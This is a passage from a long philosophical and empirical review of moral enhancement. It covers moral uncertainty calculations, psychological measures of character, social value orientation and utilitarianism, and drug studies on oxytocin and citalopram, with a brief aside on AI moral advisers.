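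Schaefer thinks Huck's case is striking because it is unusual. People who fail to do what they think is right are much more often failing to give to charity than failing to betray a friend. He therefore also supports treatments for weakness of will, as long as people choose them for themselves. Schaefer and Savulescu add that the other capacities would help Huck, since better knowledge might undermine his racist beliefs and empathy would help him understand more of what slavery meant for Jim. They also argue that people gain something from becoming consistent, even if they are as likely to resolve a contradiction in the wrong direction as in the right one, because they no longer hold beliefs that cannot all be true.

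The last argument overstates the benefit of consistency. Suppose Huck believes both that he must return Jim and that he must protect him, and exactly one of these opinions is right. If he becomes consistent by reversing one at random, he is equally likely to be right about both or wrong about both. On average he is still right about one, but Jim, whom he had been protecting despite his confusion, now has an even chance of being betrayed. If Huck reversed the mistaken opinion 60% of the time, he would be right about 1.2 opinions on average, so consistency helps only if people correct themselves in the right direction more often than not. That is plausible where their errors rest on false beliefs about the world, but it assumes something about their starting opinions as well as their reasoning.

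If the assumption is false, better reasoning will produce more consistent and effective wrongdoers. But these wrongdoers will start from different premises, so they can still correct one another. Schaefer would be reluctant to give up this advantage over direct enhancement even to prevent a catastrophe. He cites Mill's example of Marcus Aurelius, a wise emperor and philosopher who still persecuted Christians because he thought Roman society needed unity of belief to survive. A society that suppresses disagreement to prevent one disaster may be unable to correct the ideas that lead to another.

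Schaefer accepts that this makes success hard to verify. If researchers judged a treatment by whether people reached the right moral conclusions, they would be imposing their own views after all. They could test whether people spotted more contradictions after the treatment, but they would have to trust that this had made those people morally better.

Paulo (2018), in *Moral-Epistemic Enhancement*, recommends a narrower target. He classes the procedural approach as a contribution to moral epistemology, the study of how people can know what is right. He argues that one capacity, perspective-taking, almost always improves the basis for a moral decision, and he expects that nearly all ethicists could accept it as a target. Lara's paper also relies on people imagining themselves in another's place, and Savulescu objected when he read it that a sadist might imagine his victim's pain and enjoy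 it. Lara replies that vivid imagination does not guarantee pity but would be a great step forward even in the worst cases. This is hard to believe of a sadist, although it may be true of people who do harm because they have never thought about how it feels to the victim.

The same dispute has arisen over artificial moral advisers, computer programs that would help people with moral decisions without altering their brains. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe a dispassionate and consistent adviser that takes the user's own principles into account, so a user with bad principles might get consistently bad advice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a method for building human moral judgment into AI and use the allocation of donor kidneys as a test case. They are concerned with errors from ignorance, confusion and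 bias, but somebody has to decide what counts as confusion or bias. In 2020 Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers suggested a Socratic assistant that would question users instead of giving them answers. Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels proposed in 2023 that people talk to several AI mentors trained in different wisdom traditions, so that no single outlook dominates. Large language models have since made such advisers much easier to build, and a newer concern is that people will defer to them. People may get better at moral judgment if an adviser inspires them to think, but probably not if they simply obey it.

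### Weighing theories by credence

Better reasoning may still leave a designer unsure which theory is right. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that people should handle such doubt much as they handle doubt about facts. A sensible person takes an umbrella when there is a 40% chance of rain, even though it will probably stay dry. Similarly, a designer can give each moral theory a credence, her degree of belief in it from 0 to 1. For each theory, she scores an option by how good it would be if the theory were true, then multiplies that score by her credence in the theory. She adds up the results to get the option's total.

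Suppose she is choosing between a moderate and a high dose of a drug that increases cooperation. Theory A counts only the total benefit, theory B also counts fairness, and theory C gives great weight to people's control over their own motives. The credences and scores are invented.

| | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C | Weighted sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Credence | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Moderate dose | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4.7 |
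| High dose | 10 | −10 | −8 | 0.4 |

If she followed only her favourite theory, A, she would choose the high dose. Weighing all three theories leads her to the moderate dose, which scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.7, while the high dose scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.4. If her credences in B and C stayed in the same proportion, the high dose would score higher only if her credence in A were above about 0.76. Weighing the theories clearly improves what Fabiano calls practical robustness, because the designer no longer risks disaster by relying on a theory that she thinks has an even chance of being false.

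The calculation assumes that she can compare scores across theories, so that a loss of 10 on theory B is as bad as a gain of 10 on theory A is good. But there is no obvious way to compare a loss of well-being with a violation of duty. If each unit on theory A were worth 3.2 units on the others, the high dose would score highest.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord offer other methods for theories whose scores people cannot compare. One is to rescale the scores so that every theory's scores have the same spread across the options. Another, for theories that only rank the options, is to count how many alternatives each option beats. With only two doses, both methods give a tie, because half of the designer's credence favours each dose. If she adds the option of giving no drug, with a score of 0 on every theory, the moderate dose wins by both methods. It is uncomfortable that adding an option no theory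 ranks first breaks the tie.

Even where scores are comparable, a very unlikely theory can determine the result if the stakes are high enough on that theory. Suppose the designer gives a credence of 0.01 to a fourth theory, on which the high dose scores 1,000 and the moderate dose 0, and scales down her other credences so that they all still sum to 1. The high dose now gets about 10.4 and the moderate dose still gets about 4.7, so she would switch to the high dose because of a theory she considers almost certainly false. She could refuse to consider such theories, but she would need a better reason for excluding them than disliking their conclusions.

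Weighing theories also fails if they all omit the same important value, and the designer cannot detect the omission from the numbers. Moral enhancement adds a further problem, because the drug may alter her credences. Suppose she takes the moderate dose and becomes so impressed by cooperation that her credence in theory A rises to 0.8, with the remainder divided between B and C as before. The moderate dose then scores about 5.5 and the high dose about 6.2, so by the same method she should now take more. Like Steve's new opinion of violence, her higher credence may come from the drug alone, so the calculation should use the credences of people who have not taken it.

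### Small steps that people can undo

Those people could also judge the results of a small, reversible change before anyone made a larger one. Keeping a choice open is valuable when we expect to learn something that might change it. Suppose the council of Jim's town knows that each tablet per person adds 10 units of well-being, but not how much harm the next town suffers. With *d* tablets, that harm is equally likely to be 0.5*d*² or 2.5*d*² units a year.

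The council would choose ten tablets if it knew that the harm was mild, for a net benefit of 50 units a year, and two if it knew that the harm was severe, for 10 units. If it has to choose a permanent dose now, it does best with three tablets, which yield 16.5 units a year on average. It could instead begin with one tablet whose effect wears off, which yields 8.5 units a year on average, and choose the permanent dose once researchers have measured the harm. After that, it could expect 30 units a year.

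Over ten years, choosing three tablets immediately is worth 165 units, while a one-year trial followed by an informed choice is worth 278.5. Each further year of research reduces that value by 21.5 units, because the town stays on one tablet when it could be on the right dose, but a trial of up to six years is still better than choosing immediately. If the council learns nothing from the research, however, it will choose three tablets anyway and will have lost 8 units for each year it waited.

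A trial could easily fail to reveal the effects that matter most. The hostility, for example, might appear only after the whole town had taken the drug. A trial also could not settle whether fairness matters more than the total benefit, so keeping options open is more valuable when the designer is unsure what the drug does than when the designer is unsure which moral theory is true.

A small trial might also make a beneficial drug look harmful. If ten people in a town become more trusting, cheats can exploit them, and the researchers will report that the drug harms its users. If nearly everyone became more trusting and most of the cheats became more honest, the same drug might benefit the town. A designer who always stopped when a small trial did harm would never discover that benefit.

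Reversibility depends partly on the method. The review by Specker and colleagues includes the argument that biomedical means may differ from traditional ones only in that people cannot undo them. Genetic changes made before birth are mostly irreversible, but Lara regards the treatments he considers, mainly drugs and electrical stimulation, as reversible. Even so, a patient may, like Steve, refuse to go back, so the designer would need a dose that wears off and a panel of people who have not taken the drug to decide whether to offer it again.

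The panel should compare patients with how they were at the start, not at the previous step. If each step makes patients 2% less concerned about injustice, the panel might reasonably call every change trivial, but after twenty steps patients will have lost about a third of their concern. Like Steve's doctor, the panel could also reject a real improvement. A designer could guard against this by asking the panel to state in advance what results would change its mind, and by including people with different moral views.

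Lara wants to delay these treatments until doctors can keep the dose below a harmful level and be fairly sure that it will help the particular patient. How much harm this delay does depends on whether there is a treatment worth having. DeGrazia thinks that traditional moral education has had modest success at best, and quotes an estimate that about 50,000 people a day were dying from causes related to poverty. If a drug could make voters and governments even slightly more willing to prevent those deaths, each year of delay would mean many more of them. But Dubljević and Racine (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Meets Normative and Empirical Reality*, reviewed the available neurotechnologies and concluded that they had no morally enhancing effects or had negative ones. As long as that is true, doctors lose little by not prescribing them, though abandoning the research could be a serious mistake.

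Delay would do much more harm if somebody found a drug that worked and the world was in as much danger as Persson and Savulescu believe. If the chance of a global catastrophe were 1% a year and widespread use of the drug would halve it, waiting ten years would raise the chance over that decade from about 5% to nearly 10%. The designer could not learn from a small trial whether the drug would have this effect, because the people whose motives most affect the risk of nuclear war, such as heads of government and their generals, would probably not volunteer for the trial.

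## What personality and moral psychology research can measure

Any trial of a moral enhancement needs a way to measure what changed in the people who had it. If the target is honesty, the researchers also have to know whether honesty is a stable feature of a person or just a label for what people do in certain situations. Psychologists have argued about this for almost a century.

### Whether people have moral traits

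In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would find out. Children who cheated on one test were only slightly more likely than others to lie or steal on the next. The correlation between two tests was usually a little over 0.2, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that a child's score on one test exactly predicts the score on the other.

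Alice Isen and Paula Levin published a more striking result in 1972. They left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones and had a woman drop a folder of papers as each caller walked away. Fourteen of the 16 people who found a dime helped her, compared with one of the 25 who found nothing. (Fabiano cites this as a study of honesty, but it was about helping.) In another experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at a theological seminary past a man slumped in a doorway. Among students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry.

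In 1999 the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued from experiments of this kind that we attribute people's behaviour to their character when their situation mostly explains it, and that character traits, as ordinarily understood, may not exist. If this view, called situationism, is right, it is a problem for anyone who wants to enhance honesty, because a drug can't strengthen a trait that people don't have.

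Fabiano mentions several replies. The experiments may have been poor, and a repeat of the telephone study two years later found no effect of the dime. A student who hurries past the man in the doorway may be acting on a different virtue, because an audience is waiting for him. Virtues may also be real but rare. A follower of Aristotle could accept that, since Aristotle never expected most people to be virtuous, but it should worry a designer who chose honesty because many people already have it.

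A statistical reply is more useful. One act depends on so many passing circumstances that it is poor evidence about anyone's character, just as one exam question is poor evidence about a student. Averages are much better. If the correlation between any two occasions is *r*, the correlation between the averages of two separate sets of *n* occasions is

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.2, this comes to 0.71 for sets of ten occasions and 0.86 for sets of 25. William Fleeson found a similar pattern in 2001 when he had people record their behaviour several times a day. Most were talkative at some times and quiet at others, but each person's average hardly changed from one week to the next.

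So Harman can be right about single acts even if people have stable traits. Suppose that *r* is 0.2 and that a drug makes an average person more honest than 84% of the population. On a simple model, their chance of being honest on an occasion that could go either way would rise only from 50% to about 69%. That is a large effect over a lifetime of tax returns, but it is less reassuring for a single decision, such as whether a head of government launches missiles.

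Harman objected in 2009 that personality research studies only folk beliefs about personality, since most of the data are people's descriptions of themselves. Fabiano answers that people's scores stay much the same over the years, agree with ratings by friends and family, and correlate with health, income and success at work. This is good evidence that people differ in stable ways, but not yet that they differ in stable moral ways, because the questionnaires are mostly about other things.

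### Traits, strengths and stages

Fabiano compares five accounts of character that might guide deep moral enhancement. The best established is the Big Five. Psychologists asked many people how well descriptions such as keeping a tidy desk or always being prepared fitted them, then grouped the descriptions that tended to fit the same people. The five groups were openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A person's score on each comes from their answers to a questionnaire. Conscientious people tend to do better at work and wear seatbelts, and agreeable people tend to have happier marriages.

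None of the Big Five traits is plainly a virtue. Extraverts are no better morally than introverts, and conscientiousness probably makes a thief worse. Psychologists also defined the traits to overlap as little as possible. Fabiano objects that the Big Five are therefore of very little use to a designer deciding how much of one trait should go with how much of another.

Researchers developed the character strengths model to measure traits that correspond to virtues. They grouped questionnaire items under six widely admired virtues: wisdom, courage, humanity, justice, temperance and transcendence. Hughes recommended this model for moral enhancement. Its scores still rely on self-reports, which are a particular problem when measuring virtues. A vain person may rate himself as very modest, and a drug that made people think better of themselves would appear to improve them morally.

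The philosopher Nancy Snow starts from work by Walter Mischel, a leading critic of traits. In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that personality consists of clusters of beliefs, desires and feelings that a situation sets off together. They called these clusters cognitive-affective processing systems. One person who sees a spider feels afraid and backs away, while another becomes curious and leans in. Each will react in much the same way to the next spider. People behave consistently across situations that look alike to them, whether or not those situations look alike to an observer. This could explain Hartshorne and May's results, since a child who thinks copying answers is cheating may see nothing wrong with keeping a coin she has found.

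Snow counts such a system as a virtue if it serves a good social goal, such as comforting a distressed friend, and as a vice if it serves a bad one, such as taking advantage of the friend. To measure it, researchers would have to watch the same people in many situations and find out how they interpreted each one. Mischel and his colleagues did something like this with children at a summer camp. One child would become aggressive when adults warned him, another when other children teased him, and these patterns lasted through the summer. Repeating this for every virtue in a drug trial would take enormous work, and there is no standard test.

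Lawrence Kohlberg described six stages of moral reasoning. In his best-known interview question, a man cannot afford the drug that might save his dying wife, and the interviewer asks whether he should steal it. The score depends on the reasons people give for either answer. At the lowest stage, people talk about avoiding punishment. They then move on to self-interest, the approval of others, law and social order, the social contract and finally universal principles. Most adults get no further than the fourth or fifth stage. Fabiano cites studies in which people passed through the stages in order, and others in which those at higher stages were less likely to be criminals.

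He sees an advantage in a target that people already approach as they grow up, because a treatment that brought about a few more years of moral development would probably disturb a person's identity less than a change in a new direction. But the interview measures how people reason, and someone who explains universal principles well can still steal. The order of the stages also assumes a moral view. The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg undervalued care for particular people in favour of abstract justice. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found the early stages almost everywhere but no sign of the highest ones in traditional villages. Either villagers reason less well about morality than city-dwellers, or the scale favours the way educated city-dwellers talk.

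### Social value orientation

Fabiano prefers social value orientation (SVO), which researchers measure by asking people to choose how to divide money or points between themselves and a stranger. In the version that Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf published in 2011, each of six questions offers nine divisions, spaced evenly between two extremes. The table gives the extremes and the choices of two imaginary people, with the chooser's points first in each pair of numbers. Anna always picks the most equal division. Ben always picks the largest total or, where the totals are practically the same, the division best for himself.

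| Question | Extremes | Anna (equality) | Ben (largest total) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 85, 85 to 85, 15 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 to 100, 50 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 to 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 to 85, 15 | 63, 68 | 50, 100 |
| 5 | 100, 50 to 50, 100 | 75, 75 | 100, 50 |
| 6 | 100, 50 to 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| Average | | 82.17, 74.67 | 84.17, 75.83 |

Researchers turn the averages into an angle:

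SVO angle = arctan[(average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)]

Anna's angle is arctan(24.67 / 32.17), or about 37.5°. People who care only about their own points score close to 0°. Researchers call people between about 22° and 57° prosocial, and those above that range altruistic. They call people below about −12° competitive, because such people will give up points to make sure the other person gets even fewer.

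Ben scores 37.1°, almost the same as Anna, although they disagree about whether a larger total is worth more inequality, the question that Jim's cooperation pill raised. A pill that gave Anna Ben's preferences would lower her score by less than half a degree. Fabiano says that every orientation comes from a different weighting of one's own gains against other people's, and he regards this as the framework's main strength because it gives all the orientations a common measure. Such weightings can represent selfishness, altruism and spite, but not a wish for equality, which depends on the gap between one's own gains and other people's. The 2011 test includes nine further questions that distinguish people like Anna from people like Ben, and anyone testing Jim's pill would need to use them.

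One advantage of SVO over the Big Five is that it records choices, often with real money at stake, rather than self-descriptions. In 2009 Daniel Balliet, Craig Parks and Jeff Joireman combined 82 studies and found a correlation of about 0.3 between people's SVO and how much they cooperated in experimental games. That is respectable for a short test, but most of the variation in cooperation depended on other things.

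The questions cover only fairly calm decisions in which people know exactly who will get what. Fabiano points out that researchers have no good account of how emotions and social norms affect these choices. The stranger is usually anonymous, and someone who is generous to an anonymous stranger may be much less generous to a foreigner or a political opponent. Some researchers have proposed adding a third dimension for group membership, which a designer worried about parochialism would want.

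### How Fabiano scores them

Fabiano scores each framework against his five requirements. He scores the requirement that a framework fit the science as two items, whether the traits are real and whether technology could plausibly change them, and adds a seventh item, whether the traits correspond to virtues. A framework gets 2 points if it already clearly meets a requirement, 1 if further research is likely to make it do so, 0 if it would need extra assumptions, and −1 if it is unlikely to meet it. He counts four requirements double because he thinks failing them could lead directly to catastrophe. The last two rows of the table show his totals recalculated with different weights.

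| Requirement | Big Five | Character strengths | Snow's systems | SVO | Kohlberg's stages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fit with virtues | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Practical robustness (double) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Real traits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Technically feasible | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preserves identity (double) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct balance (double) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
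| Social effects (double) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Fabiano's total** | **1** | **4** | **5** | **13** | **9** |
| Equal weights | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Equal weights, but fit with virtues double | −1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

SVO scores highest, by a wide margin with Fabiano's weights and a narrow one with equal weights. If only fit with virtues counts double, Kohlberg's stages lead by 9 to 8. However, Fabiano rates the stages inconsistently, as "likely" to take account of social effects in his table but only "possibly" in the text. Using the text's rating, their total with his weights would fall from 9 to 7, and there would be a tie at 8 if only fit with virtues counted double.

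Some of the individual scores are also questionable. Fabiano gives Snow's systems 0 for practical robustness because someone has to define a good social goal, which may require a moral theory. But he gives character strengths full marks, even though someone also had to decide that temperance and transcendence were virtues. If he had given character strengths 0 for the same reason, their total would have been 0 and they would have come last.

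SVO gets 4 of its 13 points for practical robustness because it involves no moral theory. But a designer can't tell from an angle of 37° whether 45° would be better, and adding a moral judgement to settle that brings back the risk of getting it wrong. If SVO scored 0 here, like Snow's systems, and 1 for balance because of people like Anna and Ben, its total would be 7, the same as that of Kohlberg's stages with the slip corrected. The Big Five's low score seems secure, but SVO's lead depends on judgements that a reasonable person could make differently.

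All five frameworks are also accounts of traits or of stages in a person's development. Comparing them may help someone who has already decided to target traits, but it can't show that traits are a better target than the ideal agent of a moral theory. Fabiano makes a separate argument for that claim, and his table has no column for utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. To add one, researchers would need a way to measure how close a person is to the theory's ideal agent.

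### Measuring how utilitarian someone is

To measure utilitarianism, psychologists have mostly used sacrificial dilemmas. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Utilitarians generally say that somebody should push the stranger, because five deaths are worse than one. Researchers therefore called anyone who agreed "utilitarian", and some drew conclusions about the psychology of utilitarians.

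Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) asked in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* whether people who would push the stranger care more than others about humanity in general. Among the first 194 Americans they recruited online, those who endorsed the sacrifice scored higher on a questionnaire for psychopathic traits (a correlation of 0.29) and were more tolerant of ordinary dishonesty at work, such as an underpaid executive adding $3,000 a year to his expenses (0.25).

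A utilitarian might also be lenient about expense claims, so Kahane and colleagues asked another 283 people questions closer to utilitarianism's central claims. Participants imagined getting a $100 bonus and said how much they would give to a charity for people in poor countries. Those who endorsed more sacrifices said they would give slightly less (−0.12). They were also a little more likely to agree that an action isn't rational unless it serves one's own interests (0.16). Participants overall approved of more sacrifices when they themselves would be among those saved, which should make no difference to a utilitarian.

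These correlations are too small to justify calling people who would push the stranger psychopaths. The largest correlation with psychopathic traits accounts for only about 8% of the differences between people's answers, and the link with giving less was no longer distinguishable from zero once Kahane and colleagues controlled for psychopathic traits. But the people who endorsed the sacrifices didn't give more, as we would expect if the dilemmas measured concern for everyone's well-being.

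*Sidetracked by trolleys* offers the explanation that egoists also reject the rule against harming the innocent, so rejecting it is no sign of impartiality. Fabiano describes a model by the psychologist Molly Crockett that suggests how this might work in the brain. Crockett treats moral decisions as a vote among three systems. One predicts the results of each action, one relies on what has worked out well or badly in the past, and one produces an automatic aversion to doing harm. On this model, someone could decide to push the stranger because they care a great deal about the five, or because they feel less aversion than most people to killing the one.

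To separate these possibilities, Kahane, Everett and colleagues developed a questionnaire called the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (*Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, 2017). They collected 94 statements on which utilitarians and their opponents would disagree, and asked 11 philosophers, including Peter Singer, to comment on them. They then put 77 statements to 960 people online and looked for groups of statements whose answers were correlated, much as earlier psychologists had done for the Big Five. They kept nine statements, which fell into two groups.

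Five of the nine statements concern impartial beneficence, meaning equal concern for everyone's well-being even at a cost to oneself. One is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. The other four concern instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt innocent people for the greater good, for example by torturing an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. The two attitudes are almost unrelated in the general public. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* reports a correlation of 0.04 among 960 people and 0.14 in a second sample of 282. A model that treated the answers as measuring a single trait fitted the data very badly.

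The two components also correlate with different traits and attitudes. According to Kahane and colleagues, people high in impartial beneficence tend to have more empathic concern, identify more with humanity as a whole, care more about future generations and be more religious. People high in instrumental harm tend to have less empathic concern and more psychopathic traits. Agreement with an explicit summary of utilitarianism correlated more strongly with impartial beneficence (0.37) than with instrumental harm (0.16).

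A company that wanted to make people more utilitarian might judge its pill by how acceptable people find the sacrifices after taking it. In the sample of 282, acceptability ratings correlated 0.32 with instrumental harm and 0.21 with impartial beneficence. Correlations alone can't establish causes, but suppose these did reflect causes. After allowing for the slight overlap between the components, a pill that raised instrumental harm by one standard deviation would make the sacrifices about 0.30 standard deviations more acceptable. The same increase in impartial beneficence would make them only 0.17 standard deviations more acceptable. The pill would therefore appear more effective if it made people more willing to hurt others than if it made them care more about strangers.

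The figure of 0.21 surprised the researchers because the 2015 study had found no sign that people who endorsed sacrifices were more impartial. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* suggests that the wording may explain the different results, since the earlier dilemmas asked what "you" should do and the later ones asked what someone called Adam should do. A rise in people's acceptance of sacrifices could come from either component, so the company would need another test to tell which.

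The same study included a suitable test. Participants also judged dilemmas that set the greater good against their own interests or their own country, such as whether to favour compatriots when giving to charity. Utilitarian answers to these dilemmas correlated at 0.50 with impartial beneficence and only 0.07 with instrumental harm, which is indistinguishable from zero. If a pill made people readier to push the stranger but no readier to help foreigners, the company would have good reason to think it had raised the wrong component.

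Among philosophers, the components do correlate. The researchers gave the scale to 81 graduate students and academics working on ethics and found a correlation of 0.75. The obvious explanation is that utilitarian theory implies both components, so people who accept the theory accept both. The correlation may be lower among ethicists in general, because the researchers deliberately recruited from groups that lean towards utilitarianism and groups that lean against it, and leaving out people in the middle usually makes a correlation larger. The link was about as strong among the graduate students as among their seniors, so it probably doesn't come from long study of the theory.

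A designer aiming at the ideal utilitarian would therefore have to raise two traits that are largely unrelated in most people, and would need to know what happens if the drug raises only one. Aiming at a theory thus depends on trait research almost as much as aiming at a list of virtues does. This research also weakens one possible objection to theories as targets, that nobody can measure them. The Oxford scale rests on the same kind of evidence as the Big Five and has the same main weakness, since people who agree that one should give away a kidney may not give one.

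A utilitarian could respond by targeting impartial beneficence alone, which Kahane and colleagues regard as the core of the theory. Many people who reject utilitarianism would welcome more concern for distant strangers, but the average score for impartial beneficence was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint, and only 16% of people scored 5 or more. One of the five statements used to measure it is that people should not favour the well-being of those who are especially close to them. If a pill led a mother to agree with that statement, a utilitarian would count the change as an improvement, while someone who started from widely admired traits might think she had become a worse mother.

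## What experiments and simulations show when one trait is changed

The drugs that researchers have tested produce much smaller changes than turning a devoted mother into an impartial one, and the changes usually last a few hours after a single dose. Researchers usually measure them by what people do with small sums of money in a laboratory. The results still help in choosing what moral enhancement should aim at, because a drug that improves one trait often worsens another, or works only on some people.

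### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin is a hormone best known for its role in childbirth and breastfeeding. In other mammals it also helps individuals overcome their wariness of each other and form attachments. Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, tested whether it makes people more trusting. They gave male students in Zurich a nasal spray containing either 24 international units of oxytocin or a placebo, and 50 minutes later had them play a trust game. In the game, an investor starts with 12 units of money and can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them to an anonymous trustee, who also has 12. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee then decides how much, if anything, to send back.

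The 29 investors who took oxytocin sent 9.6 units on average, and the 29 who took the placebo sent 8.1. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which is large for a single dose. In a second experiment, a random device replaced the trustee, with the same chances of gain and loss. Oxytocin made no difference there, so it apparently did not just make people more willing to take risks.

The drug also made no difference to how much the trustees sent back. A drug that increased trust without making anyone more trustworthy would benefit trustees. Because the experimenter triples the money, each extra 1.5 units that an investor sends creates 3 units of new wealth. But investors who sent 12 units earned slightly less on average than those who sent 4 or 8, so the trustees kept almost all of the new wealth. A simple utilitarian would still call this an improvement, because total wealth increased.

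The statistical evidence was weak. Kosfeld and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and found a 0.029 probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.058, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. Other teams then had trouble repeating the result. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* describes a 2015 review that counted six failures. In a different test of trust, people hand over confidential information about themselves in an envelope and choose how securely to close it. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) tried twice to reproduce a large effect of oxytocin on this choice. They failed both times, though they couldn't rule out a small effect.

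Ernst Fehr, one of the original researchers, then joined a much larger replication, *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020). The team tested 677 men in Belgium and Germany, and a journal approved their plan before they collected data. Some of the men first spent a few minutes at a table with the people they would play against, and the others met nobody. Among the men who had met nobody, oxytocin raised the amount sent by about 0.5 units out of 12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 1.3. Among those who had met, the estimated effect was slightly below zero. Men who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about trust sent 1.2 units more. The data favoured a model with no effect of oxytocin by a factor of 10 to 20, depending on the assumptions.

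Declerck and colleagues also looked separately at the 332 men who had scored low on the questionnaire. In the anonymous condition, those who took oxytocin sent about 1.3 units more than those who took the placebo. Among men who had met beforehand, those who took oxytocin sent about 0.7 units less. *Oxytocin and Trust*, the researchers' commentary on their own results, suggests that sitting at the table may have made the men feel less connected to one another. But the researchers had not predicted this pattern, and splitting data into enough subgroups will usually produce some difference.

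Vogt, Bengart and colleagues tested this idea on 359 distrustful men in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust* (2025; published in a journal in August 2026). They stated the hypothesis in advance and kept everyone anonymous. Men who took oxytocin sent about 15% more. Adding 219 men from the earlier study raised the estimate to 16.9%, but 15% is the safer figure because those men's results had suggested the hypothesis. In the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, Fehr speculates that the hormone may reduce the fear of being cheated or make people expect more cooperation.

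This has not settled the matter. Kroll and colleagues, in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, tested 211 people and combined their data with data from 321 of Declerck's participants. They concluded that any effect was too small to interest most laboratories and found no sign that it depended on how trusting people already were. The setting may explain the disagreement. Vogt's men never met, whereas Kroll and colleagues set out to repeat the 2005 experiment, whose participants had spent five minutes together in a waiting area. If so, oxytocin makes distrustful men more trusting only when they don't see anybody, which would limit its use for moral enhancement.

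Even on the favourable reading, oxytocin brings distrustful men closer to everyone else, so it would be hard to use it to push a population outside its normal range, as deep moral enhancement might require. The game can't quite establish this, however, because Declerck's more trusting men already sent 9.7 of their 12 units on the placebo, which left little room for any drug to raise that amount.

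### Favouring one's own group

A more trusting population might be worse if people trusted only their own group. In 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave Dutch men oxytocin or a placebo. In one test, the men decided whether to sacrifice one person, who had a typically Dutch, German or Arab name, to save five. The name made little difference to men who had taken the placebo, but those who had taken oxytocin were more reluctant to sacrifice somebody with a Dutch name than somebody with a foreign one.

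The change came mostly from greater concern for the Dutch and much less from hostility towards foreigners. Frances Chen and colleagues replied that goodwill towards one group need not come at another's expense. That is true of smiles, but when something is scarce, such as kidneys or places in a lifeboat, a drug that increases concern only for compatriots makes foreigners worse off even if nobody likes them any less.

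Oxytocin may also make people more willing to lie for their group. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders* summarises an experiment in which 60 men predicted coin tosses and reported their own results, with good results benefiting their group. The men who had taken oxytocin lied more and did so faster.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In 2012 Salomon Israel and colleagues let people give money to their own group or to a larger pool that also benefited another group, and oxytocin increased both kinds of giving. In 2017 Nina Marsh and colleagues asked 183 people to donate to poor locals and to refugees. Oxytocin made people with few xenophobic attitudes give more to refugees. It did not increase donations from more xenophobic participants unless they also learned that their peers had been generous, in which case their donations to refugees rose by 74%. *Oxytocin has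 opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) reports a recent study in which a dose increased donations among men who had experienced more adversity as children.

Oxytocin is the obvious real counterpart to Jim's cooperation pill, but the evidence that it makes groups more hostile is too mixed to prove Fabiano right. The evidence does support his more general claim that the effects are hard to predict. A designer who knew only that oxytocin "increases trust" would have mispredicted the size of its effect, and perhaps the direction, in distrustful men who had just met.

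### Citalopram and the choice of target

Citalopram is an antidepressant that increases serotonin between nerve cells. In a 2010 experiment, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave about 30 healthy volunteers a single 30 mg dose, and on other days a placebo or atomoxetine, a drug that improves attention. The volunteers judged moral dilemmas, including whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. They also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything.

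After taking citalopram, people were less likely to say it was acceptable to push the man, and they rejected fewer unfair offers. Crockett and colleagues explained both results as a stronger aversion to harming others, since pushing kills the man and rejecting an offer costs the other player money. Atomoxetine, which helps people concentrate, made no clear difference to either result, so citalopram's effect probably didn't come from clearer thinking.

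Whether this was an improvement depends on the target:

| Change after citalopram | Simple utilitarian | Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one to save five | Designer who compares traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less willing to push the man | Worse | Better | More averse to doing harm |
| Rejects fewer unfair offers | Better in a single game, because no money goes to waste | No clear verdict | Less ready to punish unfairness |

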